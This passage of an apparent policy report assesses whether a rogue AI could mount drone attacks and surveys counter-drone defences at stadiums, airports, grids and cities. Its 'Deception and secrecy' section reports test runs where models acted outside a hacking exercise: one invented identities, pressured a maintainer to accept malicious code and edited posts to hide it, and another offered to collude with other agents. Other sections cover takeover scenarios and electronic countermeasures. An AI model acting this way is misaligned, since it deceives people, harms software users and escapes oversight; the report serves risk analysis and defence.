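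Results varied sharply between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Preparing a drone for flight involves picking up and fitting awkward objects, so it is probably more like loading a dishwasher than walking across a room.

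Better supporting software can make up for some of this. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave a model called GPT Astra a memory of the room and a library of ready-made skills, such as picking things up and opening drawers. The model then guided a real humanoid robot to tidy a kitchen it had not seen before, without extra training. A rogue AI might be able to assemble something similar, but it would first have to obtain a robot, and for now people would be easier to find.

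### Piloting and coordination

Language models react too slowly to fly a drone directly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that a walking robot needs about 83 commands a second to control its joints, while the models they tested could give one only every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A quadcopter flying at 20 m/s would cover 50 to 100 metres in that time. The models did much better when they supervised a separate controller that handled the movements. Since ordinary drones can follow a set route, an AI could choose the destinations and leave the steering to the aircraft.

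Berman and colleagues also tested navigation, a separate skill, by having models steer a real robot dog once around an office corridor using only its camera. Every model failed. Some steered the robot past the turning, and others continued as if it had turned when it had not.

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs found a similar weakness with Drone-Bench, which tests whether models can program a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs split the job into five parts: mapping the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. It compared 15 models from three developers with software its staff had written with help from AI coding tools.

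The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the staff's software on four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average result matched on only three. With a real drone, it followed the person more closely than the staff's software did, but it mapped the office poorly and flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Anthropic considers mapping the only capability still missing, although the drones flew slowly in one office with few people around.

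Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a separate set of tests of fast outdoor flight, run only in simulation. Five models each wrote flight software for a small drone and improved it over a fixed number of test flights. The best model's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, but averaged 20% across nine settings. Almost every launch failed when the car was hard to see or took evasive action. Power stations and airports do not move, so the easier settings are a better guide to the risk they face.

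Four of the five models could fly a route with a good satellite navigation signal. When interference cut off the signal, the best of them finished within five metres of the destination on only about a third of flights, and no model coped with the hardest test of false signals. The models worked alone, without internet access, so Anthropic treats the results as a minimum estimate of what they can do. It also expects materials and manufacturing equipment to keep limiting attackers for now.

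There is less evidence on whether an AI could direct many drones at once. In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), an AI wrote the software that a person uses to monitor and command a drone. Three generations of the researchers' students had previously developed similar software by hand. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* that Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon competition in early 2026 with a plan for Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a fleet. People would have been able to watch the system and shut it down. Anthropic did not win, and a proposal is weak evidence that the idea works.

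### Deception and secrecy

A capable AI is a threat only if it is also willing to harm people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw models act against real people and organisations without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a test in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were turned off.

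In 10 of those runs, a model went outside the exercise and took harmful or unauthorised action online. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had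 left behind.

An AI recruiting helpers for a drone attack would need the same skills of deception and persistence. But these models acted only online and did not try to buy, move or control anything physical. They were also trying to finish a task that people had given them, so they were not pursuing aims of their own. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible. AISI stresses that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere.

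It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so believing it was only a test cannot fully explain what it did.

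The incident also shows that such activity can go unnoticed for days. The harmful actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff did not detect unusual data leaving its systems until 28 July. They stopped every run within about an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests. One dated from January 2026, but the company did not find it until August because its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. In those tests, the models had been told they were in a simulation, and the company held full records of what they did. A rogue AI running on its own servers would leave its developer no such records.

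*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Physical preparations should be easier to notice than hacking, because purchases leave records and helpers may talk. If an attack needed ten helpers, and each independently had a 10% chance of alerting the police, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An AI that hijacked an existing fleet would avoid most of this risk of detection, so securing commercial drones is especially important.

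### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise in which officials and analysts considered what a government would do if an AI took over machines on a large scale. RAND ran it four times in 2025, with a different group of 11 to 14 players each time. They played senior US national security officials advising the president. Only one group consisted entirely of current or former government staff, and the others included many researchers.

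The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The players most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the right response depended on it. They thought the US should prepare to confront China if China had launched the attack, but would need China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. Police and site operators would face a smaller version of this problem in a drone attack, since they might not be able to tell from the aircraft alone whether a terrorist, a state or an AI had sent them.

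The players also found that the government lacked several things it would need:

- **Rapid analysis of AI.** It could not quickly study an unfamiliar AI, judge the threat and find a way to counter it. Much of the expertise is in private companies.
- **Resilient infrastructure.** Players expected the attack to compromise critical systems so badly that they would need backups. One group pointed out that normal communications might also be unreliable.
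- **A plan for compromised robots.** Nobody had a way to find the affected machines, track them and shut them down without turning off everything else.

Some players wanted physical shutdown switches built into machines, because an AI that had taken over the software might block a remote command. Others worried about the security of such switches and about civil rights. Two groups also discussed what the public should do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for recovery.

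The exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, because its scenario assumed that the AI had already succeeded. It also took place before the AISI incident and the release of the most recent models. Its list of preparations is more useful. Several of them, including plans to neutralise dangerous drones, would also help against a human attacker, and players called these "no-regret" options.

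### Disabling the defences

An AI might attack the computers that run a counter-drone system instead of trying to fly drones past it. An intruder could hide a real drone from the operator, fill the screen with false ones or turn the sensors off. False alarms alone might let a drone through if they led staff to ignore a real warning.

Evidence from related systems gives reason for concern. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Claude made the work much faster, though its purpose was to find weaknesses for defenders to fix. Mythos 5's attempt to corrupt a public software project suggests another route. Security products often include public code, so equipment for many sites could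 already contain a hidden flaw when it is installed.

The DJI case supports Buterin's precondition of local control, because one mistake on a central server exposed machines in 24 countries. But DJI could also fix the fault centrally, whereas if 20 sites each had their own operator, some would probably install a fix late.

Suppose that a well-run shared system for 20 sites has a 5% chance of a breach, which would blind them all. Suppose also that 20 separate systems are less well maintained, so that each has a 15% chance. These figures are only illustrative:

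| | One shared system | 20 separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites blinded | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that at least one is blinded | 5% | 96% |
| Chance that ten or more are blinded | 5% | About 1 in 4,000 |

Separate systems would make it easier for an attacker to hit any one site, but an attacker who wants to cripple a country would benefit more from a shared system. The figures for separate systems assume that the sites do not share a flaw. A reasonable compromise would be for sites to share information about drones over a network, but for each to be able to keep detecting and responding to drones if the connection fails or staff stop trusting it.

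*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends that autonomous systems have hardware that rejects any command without a valid digital key. This could stop an intruder from turning interceptor drones against bystanders. It would not help an operator whose radar had stopped showing the attackers, so sites would still need staff who can check the sky with a separate camera or their own eyes.

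### Would an AI choose drones?

Even if a rogue AI could use drones, it might choose another method of attack. Smith and colleagues expect such an AI to act through computer systems, at least at first, because that is where it exists. Hacking doesn't require batteries or helpers, and an AI can try again if it fails. Otto and SammyDMartin think attackers have a greater advantage in biological attacks than in physical ones, so an AI that wanted to kill as many people as possible might prefer a pathogen.

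Attacking infrastructure could also hurt the AI itself. Gruetzemacher lists five things that an AI operating worldwide would need: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. An AI that blacked out a region might shut down some of its own computers. The blackout would also give governments a reason to cut power and networks to contain the AI. This argument applies more to power stations than to stadiums or airports, which an AI does not need.

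The main reply is that hijacking drones is itself a form of hacking. If an AI has already broken into a delivery company's servers, using the company's drones would take little extra effort. The attack in RAND's exercise began this way, and drones were one of several kinds of machine compromised. Drones can also damage equipment that is not connected to any network. A biological attack would need laboratories and probably human helpers, and it would be poorly suited to an AI whose goal was to threaten a government rather than cause mass death.

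An AI might not choose the best method. The Mythos 5 agent kept looking for new ways to finish its task and tried some that were unlikely to work. A rogue AI that had failed at hacking or extortion might similarly turn to drones.

The sceptics are probably right that an attack would be slow and easy to discover if it relied on buying hundreds of drones and recruiting people to launch them. They are less convincing about hijacked drones used alongside a wider cyberattack. The earliest warning of that kind of attack might come from the computer network of a drone company or the targeted site, hours or days before any drones appeared.

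### Evidence that would settle the question

Better tests could answer part of the question by requiring a model to complete the whole job in one attempt, outdoors, with several real aircraft, unreliable satellite signals and a defence that responds. Government laboratories could run them safely with harmless drones and keep the sensitive details private. If the newest models failed repeatedly, that would be good evidence that an AI-piloted attack is still some way off.

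Tests of hijacking should examine the companies rather than the AI. Independent specialists could try to break into commercial drone fleets and counter-drone software, then publish how many had serious faults and how long the repairs took. Researchers could also study whether a model can persuade informed volunteers to run errands for a stranger, and how often the volunteers become suspicious.

No test can prove what a future AI will want, so records of real incidents matter as well. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated cases in ordinary use, and level 3 is a consistent pattern across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5 the means of control have failed.

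One of their seven warning signs is an AI that acquires resources without permission, which includes recruiting people. The AISI incident on its own would fit level 1 because, although it reached real people, it happened during a test. If an AI in ordinary use were confirmed to have hired someone to handle equipment for its own purposes, or to have taken over a fleet of machines, that would be much stronger evidence of danger than another high test score.

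## What protects stadiums, airports, power plants and cities today

An AI that sent drones to attack a civilian site would face whatever defences the site had that day. At a World Cup match in the summer of 2026, these included radar, a trained crew and a charged interceptor drone. At a US power station, staff might detect the drone, but they would normally have to wait for it to land before doing anything about it.

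### The World Cup operation

Eleven US cities hosted 78 matches of the men's football World Cup between 11 June and 19 July 2026. According to the head of the White House's World Cup task force, all 78 matches and one fan festival in each host city had equipment that could stop a drone in flight (ABC News, *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology*, 2026).

This was far more protection than US venues normally get. Since 2018, stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times, according to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The National Football League counted about a dozen drone incursions at its stadiums in the 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023.

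On World Cup match days, aircraft needed permission to fly below 3,000 feet within three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) of a stadium. Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026) reports that pilots who broke the rule risked a fine of up to $100,000. Fan festivals had smaller restricted zones, and flights were also restricted around team hotels and training grounds. These restrictions only keep away pilots who know about them and intend to obey.

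The FBI commanded the defence in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and branches of DHS commanded it in the other eight cities. About 60 state and local officers took a two-week FBI course and then worked under federal supervision. CSIS found that the defence teams' radars, radio sensors and cameras were largely the same as the military's. Their countermeasures were different, because a stray projectile or a falling drone could hit the crowd, and jamming could disrupt the many other radio signals in a stadium. Crews had systems that take over a drone's control link and land the drone in a chosen spot. The only physical countermeasure officials made public was an interceptor drone that catches its target in a net and tows it away.

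*One day protecting the World Cup* (Murray, 2026) describes how a Coast Guard team worked at a stadium in California. One operator watched the sensors from a vehicle in the car park, and another stood beside the $1 million interceptor. Others sat in a control room a few miles away with the FBI, the FAA and local police. When a drone appeared, the team checked its serial number against the FAA's list of approved aircraft. If it was not listed, they judged how dangerous it was, sent officers to find the pilot and chose a response.

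Before one match, a sensor failed to connect because somebody had programmed it for a different mission. The team found and fixed the mistake. One technician told Murray that much of the equipment had arrived at the last minute and was difficult to get working.

At an earlier match, a drone flew quickly towards the same stadium. The mission commander kept the drone away while a police officer drove towards it, trying to get between it and the stadium. Officers found the pilot, who wanted a video of the game, within four minutes, and the interceptor stayed on the ground.

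Finding a pilot in four minutes was quick for police work, but crews could not rely on that alone to stop an attack. Officials who ran the tournament's air defence told CSIS that they had roughly 90 seconds from detection to decide what to do. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 1.8 kilometres in that time, and 4.8 kilometres in four minutes. A racing drone at 45 m/s could fly from the edge of the restricted zone to the stadium in about two minutes.

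The check against the FAA's list would also do little to stop an AI that had hijacked an approved drone. At least in Kansas City, World Cup organisers reduced this risk by approving few flights in advance, according to Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security* (2026). A city where delivery drones fly all day could not approve so few flights.

### Drones stopped in the air and drones taken from pilots

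The FBI had detected about 1,600 drones in the World Cup's restricted zones by mid-July, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). Federal agencies seized more than 700 over the whole tournament.

During the World Cup, agencies intercepted some drones in the air and took others from the people flying them, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026). The FBI's director said that officers "took down over 700 drones", but they did not stop all of them in flight. The official announcement at the end of the tournament, U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026), gives a single total for both methods.

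By early July 2026, officials protecting the FIFA World Cup had detected 1,139 drones, mitigated more than 300 "without the use of force" and seized more than 500, according to DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026). They did not disclose their methods, but "without the use of force" probably refers mostly to electronic countermeasures.

The 300 mitigated drones and the 500 seized drones may overlap, because officers would normally seize a drone they had just forced to land. If all 300 were among the 500, officers seized about 200 without stopping them in flight. If none were, officers seized all 500 that way. Police therefore made between about 40% and 100% of the seizures up to that point by finding a pilot or a drone on the ground.

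The totals also show that detecting a drone often did not lead to capturing it, since nobody seized about 900 of the detected drones. Many of their pilots had probably landed and left before officers arrived, which is a good enough result when the pilot is a hobbyist.

### Why hobby pilots are a weak test

Nearly all of the drones seized at the World Cup were ordinary hobby models. A security specialist told ABC7 Los Angeles that most of the pilots were "careless and clueless" people who wanted pictures of the players. In The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026), a co-founder of Airspace Link, which ran software for the defence in Kansas City, called high-risk flights "a small slice of the total".

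Such pilots make almost every step of the defence easier. They fly common models, so radio sensors are likely to recognise the signals. They stand close enough for police to reach them, usually fly one drone at a time, and hover to film instead of diving at the crowd. They also have no reason to keep flying once an officer tells them to land. Someone planning an attack could remove most of these advantages, and an AI flying several self-guided drones at once might remove them all.

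Another limit is that the figures include only the drones that sensors or people noticed, so nobody can calculate from them what share went undetected. And since nobody is known to have attacked a match with drones, the tournament can't be used to estimate how often the defence would have stopped an attack.

Within a week of the opening match, a hacker group linked to Iran claimed to have broken into the FBI's counter-drone video feeds. According to CSIS, a cybersecurity company found that the group's evidence was old marketing footage. This discredited the claim but did not show how well the system's computers would resist a capable intruder.

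Still, the tournament tested how well agencies could work together. In May, DHS had warned that different agencies' systems could interfere with each other and leave gaps in coverage. Kansas City put 17 federal, state and local agencies on one shared map, so that police could tell an approved drone from an intruder without calling the other agencies. Crews practised the routine hundreds of times under pressure, with real crowds present.

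Experience with hobby drones also helps against a simple attack, because an amateur attacker might buy the same models. DroneDJ makes this point when explaining why officials would not ignore any unauthorised flight. Skilled pilots could better test defences against a planned attack by flying harmless drones at an empty stadium, several at a time and without warning the crew. The public would learn more from the number that got through, published without saying where or how, than from the number of drones seized.

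### The alleged plot against a UFC event

In the most serious drone plot reported that summer, police made arrests before the alleged attackers flew any drones. Prosecutors allege that a group planned to fly drones with explosives into a mixed martial arts show that the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) held on the White House lawn on 14 June, and to shoot people as they fled.

Investigators discovered the plot without the help of counter-drone equipment. The parents of a 19-year-old suspect in Ohio told police that he had been buying weapons and that his online activity worried them, according to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*. The FBI learned of the threat on 10 June, four days before the show. Agents interviewed the suspect the next day and found other members of the group through messages on his phone, according to the Justice Department's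 *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*. Some of the messages discussed power grids as possible targets.

Smyth (2026), in *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot*, reported in July that prosecutors had obtained indictments against eight men. Two had pleaded not guilty, and a judge had scheduled their trial for 14 September. The charges are unproven, and it is unclear how close the group came to acting. A Secret Service official told reporters that the event "was never at risk" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but a federal prosecutor in Ohio thought at least one person had probably been on the way to Washington.

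The case fits the earlier argument that a plot becomes easier to discover as more people join it, whether a person or an AI directs them. This is a good reason to fund ordinary police work as well as radar, although police work would help less against an AI that hijacked a fleet of drones.

### Federal money and what remains after an event

Congress provided $500 million in 2025 for a programme that helps state and local authorities buy counter-drone equipment. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) awarded half of it to the 11 host states and the Washington region only 25 days after applications closed. A dispute in Congress then shut down most of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, for 76 days, and recipients could not get the money. Kansas City had filed its paperwork the day before the shutdown began. The Drone Girl reports that Philadelphia and New York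 struggled to get their equipment working in time.

A separate DHS programme gave the host cities $625 million for security, planning and other costs. The White House's *Federal Success Stories & Metrics* (2026) puts the total awarded to states and cities at more than $1.2 billion. The listed items reach that total only if they include the full $500 million for counter-drone equipment and about $100 million for public transport. Yet in late August, FEMA still had to distribute the second $250 million, according to Route Fifty.

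The first $250 million went to 12 recipients, an average of about $21 million each. The second half is meant for every state and territory, so each will probably receive much less. An equal split among the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories would give each about $4.5 million. With that, a state could buy sensors for a few sites or four interceptors like those at the World Cup, but it could not protect every stadium and power station.

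The grants for the host cities run until September 2028 and don't pay for upkeep after that. CSIS points out that most host cities have no lasting budget for their systems or for the officers trained to use them. Los Angeles is in a better position because it will host the Olympics in 2028. Missouri bought $14.2 million of equipment, and it is unclear whether the state will maintain it once the money runs out.

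The Coast Guard's part of the operation was temporary from the start. Its crew began removing antennas and cables after the crowd left, and a day later few signs of its presence remained. An attacker free to choose the date could wait until the equipment was gone, and an AI might wait longer than most people would.

A new law, described in a later section, lets local police provide some of this protection without federal crews. Kost (2026), in *NYPD says it will shoot down unauthorized drones over US Open*, reported in August that New York's police would be the first local force to do so on its own authority. They planned to protect the US Open tennis tournament, which expected 1.2 million visitors over several weeks. This was again a single event, but the trained officers will remain in the city for later ones.

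### Airports

A counter-drone crew at a World Cup match can leave when it ends, but an airport needs protection nearly every hour of the year and has to keep its own aircraft flying. Airports usually respond to a drone by stopping flights until the sky seems clear, which protects passengers but causes much of the disruption that an intruder might want.

Gatwick Airport, near London, closed its runway for more than a day in December 2018 after people reported drones, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Sussex Police recorded 109 sightings from witnesses they considered credible but never found a culprit. Their chief constable accepted that some witnesses may have seen drones that the police had sent up to search. Gatwick and Heathrow both invested in counter-drone equipment soon after the closure.

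Drone sightings disrupted several European airports in the autumn of 2025. Copenhagen stopped flights for nearly four hours on 22 September. Munich stopped them on two consecutive evenings in early October, stranding thousands of passengers. By early November, sightings had also interrupted flights in Berlin, Brussels and Gothenburg. Officials in several countries suspected a hostile state, but investigators had little physical evidence. Some reports may have been mistaken, especially after news of the first closures led more people to watch the sky.

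A wave of reported drone sightings in New Jersey in late 2024 shows how easily people misjudge what they see in the sky. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips within a few weeks, but only about 100 produced leads worth following up. US agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near US airports each month, according to Reuters, but a report from a pilot or passer-by does not prove that there was a drone.

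Good sensors could let an airport dismiss a false drone report and reopen within minutes, but airports are hard places for sensors to work. When the FAA evaluated detection equipment at several US airports in 2016 and 2017, it found more radio interference than expected and many false detections, which staff had to spend time sorting out. The equipment has improved since then. In 2021 the FAA began testing newer systems at five airports, partly to find out whether they would interfere with aircraft or air traffic control. The risk of interference is a serious obstacle to using electronic countermeasures near a runway, because airliners rely on radio and satellite signals to navigate and land.

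An AI whose only goal was disruption might therefore need just one cheap drone, or a set of convincing false reports from invented witnesses, to close a runway for hours. Sensors that airport staff trust would be the best protection against both. If the AI's goal were instead to destroy aircraft, stopping flights would protect airliners in the air or about to take off, but not those parked at the terminal.

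### Power plants and grids

Power companies have permanent sites and professional security staff, but few can do anything about a drone in flight. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability and security standards for the grid, runs a security exercise called GridEx every two years. Hundreds of organisations took part in the eighth, in November 2025. NERC published its assessment in 2026, and Utility Dive reported on the results.

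The exercise simulated a coordinated attack by a foreign state. In one scenario, several drones attacked both a nuclear power station's switchyard, which connects the plant to the grid, and a separate transformer station. Participants said different government agencies gave them different guidance on which laws applied and which detection equipment they could use. NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to identify equipment that companies may lawfully use and to explain what help the governments would provide during an attack.

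GridEx tests plans and communication, so it did not measure how many drones a real site could detect or stop. But many of its participants, who would have to respond to a real attack, did not know what they were allowed to do. They would have to use some of the roughly 90 seconds available to find out.

A NERC vice president told Utility Dive that utilities use sensors to learn what normal drone traffic near their important sites looks like. But they can only deal with a drone once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". US law treats a drone like any other aircraft, and companies fear the penalties for interfering with one. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, lists "counter-drone measures" among its members' defences, but these probably involve detecting drones and calling the police more than stopping drones in the air.

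A record of normal traffic helps staff notice an unfamiliar drone that keeps returning. The record would be less useful if an AI hijacked an aircraft that belonged there, such as one a utility uses to inspect power lines. Utilities could reduce this risk by keeping a schedule of their own flights and treating any unscheduled flight as suspicious.

Most drone incidents near infrastructure so far seem to involve surveillance rather than attacks, according to an executive at SkySafe, which sells drone-tracking services. There has been at least one exception. In 2021, federal officials warned police about a drone that had crashed the year before and appeared to have been modified to damage energy equipment.

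The FAA has proposed letting operators of critical infrastructure apply for limits on drone flights over their sites. The FAA's administrator said the agency will look at power plants and other sensitive locations, according to Reuters. A restricted zone would keep out many innocent flights and make it easier to judge whether the remaining ones are threats, but it would not stop an attacker.

Nuclear plants have the strongest security of any civilian power stations, with armed guards, fences and thick concrete around the reactor, but as of 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not require them to be able to stop drones. An earlier analysis for the commission concluded that a commercially available drone could not exploit any weakness serious enough to release radiation. Since 2024, plants have had to report drones that fly over them, which helps investigators but does not protect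 the plant during the flight.

The commission's position is reasonable with respect to radiation, because a small drone carries very little compared with what a reactor building can withstand. But its analysis covered the drones then on sale, and an AI coordinating many aircraft could attempt attacks that a single pilot could not. The analysis also covered the release of radiation but not the loss of electricity supply, which was the danger in the GridEx scenario. The switchyard in that scenario was outside the reactor building.

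### Cities

Most cities protect events rather than the city as a whole. A vice president of Airspace Link told Route Fifty that officials in some of the 50 largest US cities still think of drones as something the police fly and see no reason to have their own plan. Airspace Link sells planning software, so it has an interest in saying this, but the other evidence is consistent with it. Local authorities have little guidance on managing low airspace, and most police departments have no unit for it.

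Kansas City has gone further than most cities by keeping its World Cup system, which it now uses every day to keep delivery drones, emergency services and other aircraft out of one another's way. The system's record of lawful flights would help anyone trying to detect an attack. However, the system mainly coordinates pilots who cooperate, and it does not stop drones. Kansas City's police and their partners made 48 seizures during the tournament, when the police had federal help and extra staff. They would have fewer people available on an ordinary weekday.

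Washington also has year-round restrictions. Drones may not fly within 15 miles of Reagan National Airport without permission, and the capital has military air defences, which were mainly a response to the threat from aeroplanes. In 2015, radar at the White House failed to detect a small quadcopter that crashed on the grounds. The equipment there is certainly better now, but that doesn't mean the rest of the city is better protected.

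Covering a whole city would be expensive, mostly because of the staff required. If each set of sensors can reliably cover a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres, or about 12.6 square kilometres, a city of 800 square kilometres, slightly larger than New York, would need at least 64 sets. It would need more in practice because the circles must overlap and tall buildings block the view. Adding an interceptor at each location, at the World Cup price, would cost another $64 million. Keeping three people on duty at each location would require nearly 200 people at any one time, and about five times as many on the payroll to cover nights, weekends and holidays.

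A city could reduce the cost by monitoring its whole airspace but stationing crews only near its most important sites. It could then warn a hospital or power station earlier than the site's own sensors would. This warning might be the most useful thing a city could add, because it would give sites that can stop a drone more time to do so and at least let people at other sites move indoors.

The table compares what the four kinds of site have now, mostly from US evidence.

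| | Coverage | Permanence | Ability to act against a drone in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadiums | Strong at World Cup matches, rare at ordinary events | Crews leave after the event; host-city grants end in September 2028 | Yes, when a trained and authorised crew is present |
| Airports | Some have sensors; many closures still begin with a sighting | Permanent where installed | Limited; airports usually stop flights instead |
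| Power plants and grids | Detection at some important sites | Permanent | Very little; utilities normally wait until the drone lands |
| Cities | Mostly individual events; a shared map of drone flights in Kansas City | A few lasting systems and newly trained police units | Police at selected events |

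## Can drones that fly without a radio link be stopped?

Crews at the World Cup relied heavily on the radio link between a drone and its pilot to find and stop drones. If a drone had no such link, defenders would need radar or cameras to find it and a physical countermeasure to stop it, and few civilian sites have both.

### What electronic countermeasures act on

A jammer breaks a drone's control link by transmitting noise that drowns out the pilot's commands. Small drones mostly use the same unlicensed frequencies as Wi-Fi, so even a moderately powerful jammer can break the link, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026). The drone then hovers, lands or flies home, depending on its settings. Some drones resist jamming by hopping between frequencies, though some jammers can follow the hops.

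Jamming is technically easy, but it can also block other important communications, as MarketBeat's *Nets and high-tech hijackings* points out. Jamming the control link also has no effect on a drone that flies without remote commands.

**Satellite navigation.** A jammer can also block the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate, or a transmitter can send false ones that make it miscalculate its position. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, which makes them easier to fake. Most small drones need satellite navigation to follow a set route, respect a no-fly boundary or return home, according to Sharifi and colleagues.

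Jamming GPS is the only standard electronic method that can affect a drone flying a set route with no pilot. The result is hard to control because a drone that loses GPS may drift in any direction, including over a crowd. According to *How Counter-Drone Technologies Are Evolving*, jamming also blocks GPS for everyone else nearby, and some drones can navigate without it by following the terrain with a camera or estimating their position from speed and heading. These alternatives are less accurate, but they may be accurate enough to hit a target as large as a power station.

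In a **takeover**, the defender's equipment imitates the pilot's controller and orders the drone to land. The defender has to know how that model of drone communicates and find a weakness in the link. Sharifi and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers injected commands into a drone whose Wi-Fi link used an old, easily broken form of encryption. Takeover fails if the drone accepts no radio commands in flight.

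### The objection to takeover tools

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects to takeover even when it works. *Government Playing a Dangerous Game With Drone Cybersecurity* (Stanley, 2026) argues that nobody can ensure that only the police use a software flaw. If a government knows how to hijack a drone model and does not tell the manufacturer, criminals can use the same flaw against anyone who owns one. Companies that sell takeover tools also make money from finding flaws and leaving them open.

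These companies reveal little about their methods, so Stanley cannot tell whether they use secret flaws or well-known weaknesses, such as unencrypted links. He doubts that manufacturers have built in back doors. As the ACLU's member of an FAA advisory committee in 2023, he recommended banning back doors and requiring anyone who discovers a flaw to tell the manufacturer immediately.

The main argument for takeover is that it brings a drone down gently, so nothing falls on people below and the crew can inspect the drone afterwards. D-Fend Solutions, which sells such a system, advertises "safe landings and controlled outcomes". No other method of stopping a drone in the air is as good at bringing down a hobbyist's quadcopter gently from above a full stadium.

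But landing one drone safely at a stadium leaves other drones with the same flaw vulnerable. The ACLU's objection is stronger if the attacker might be a rogue AI, because an AI that is good at finding flaws could discover the ones vendors keep secret and use them to hijack a delivery fleet. Since takeover does not work on self-guided drones, the public would be accepting this risk mainly to guard against careless pilots. RAND's idea of having drones obey a keep-out signal would not depend on a secret flaw.

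### How far these drones have spread in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals, which gives them a strong reason to use drones that fly without them. Fibre-optic drones make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The share may differ in other forces.

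In November 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president reported that Russian forces were flying more fibre-optic Molniya drones, which are hard to detect and fly at a height of about 50 metres (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026). Epirus (2026), a US company that makes microwave weapons, reports that a Ukrainian minister has put the range of Russia's fibre-optic FPVs at 50 kilometres (31 miles).

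The spread of machine vision, in which software steers using camera images, is harder to measure, and there is no reliable figure for the share of drones that have it. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that several types of Russian weapon carry a civilian computing module for this purpose. Russia's long-range Geran drones, its version of the Shahed-136, can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026).

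Jamming can also become less effective against weapons that still use satellites. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian electronic warfare, and researchers credit upgraded satellite equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). Drone makers could make similar improvements.

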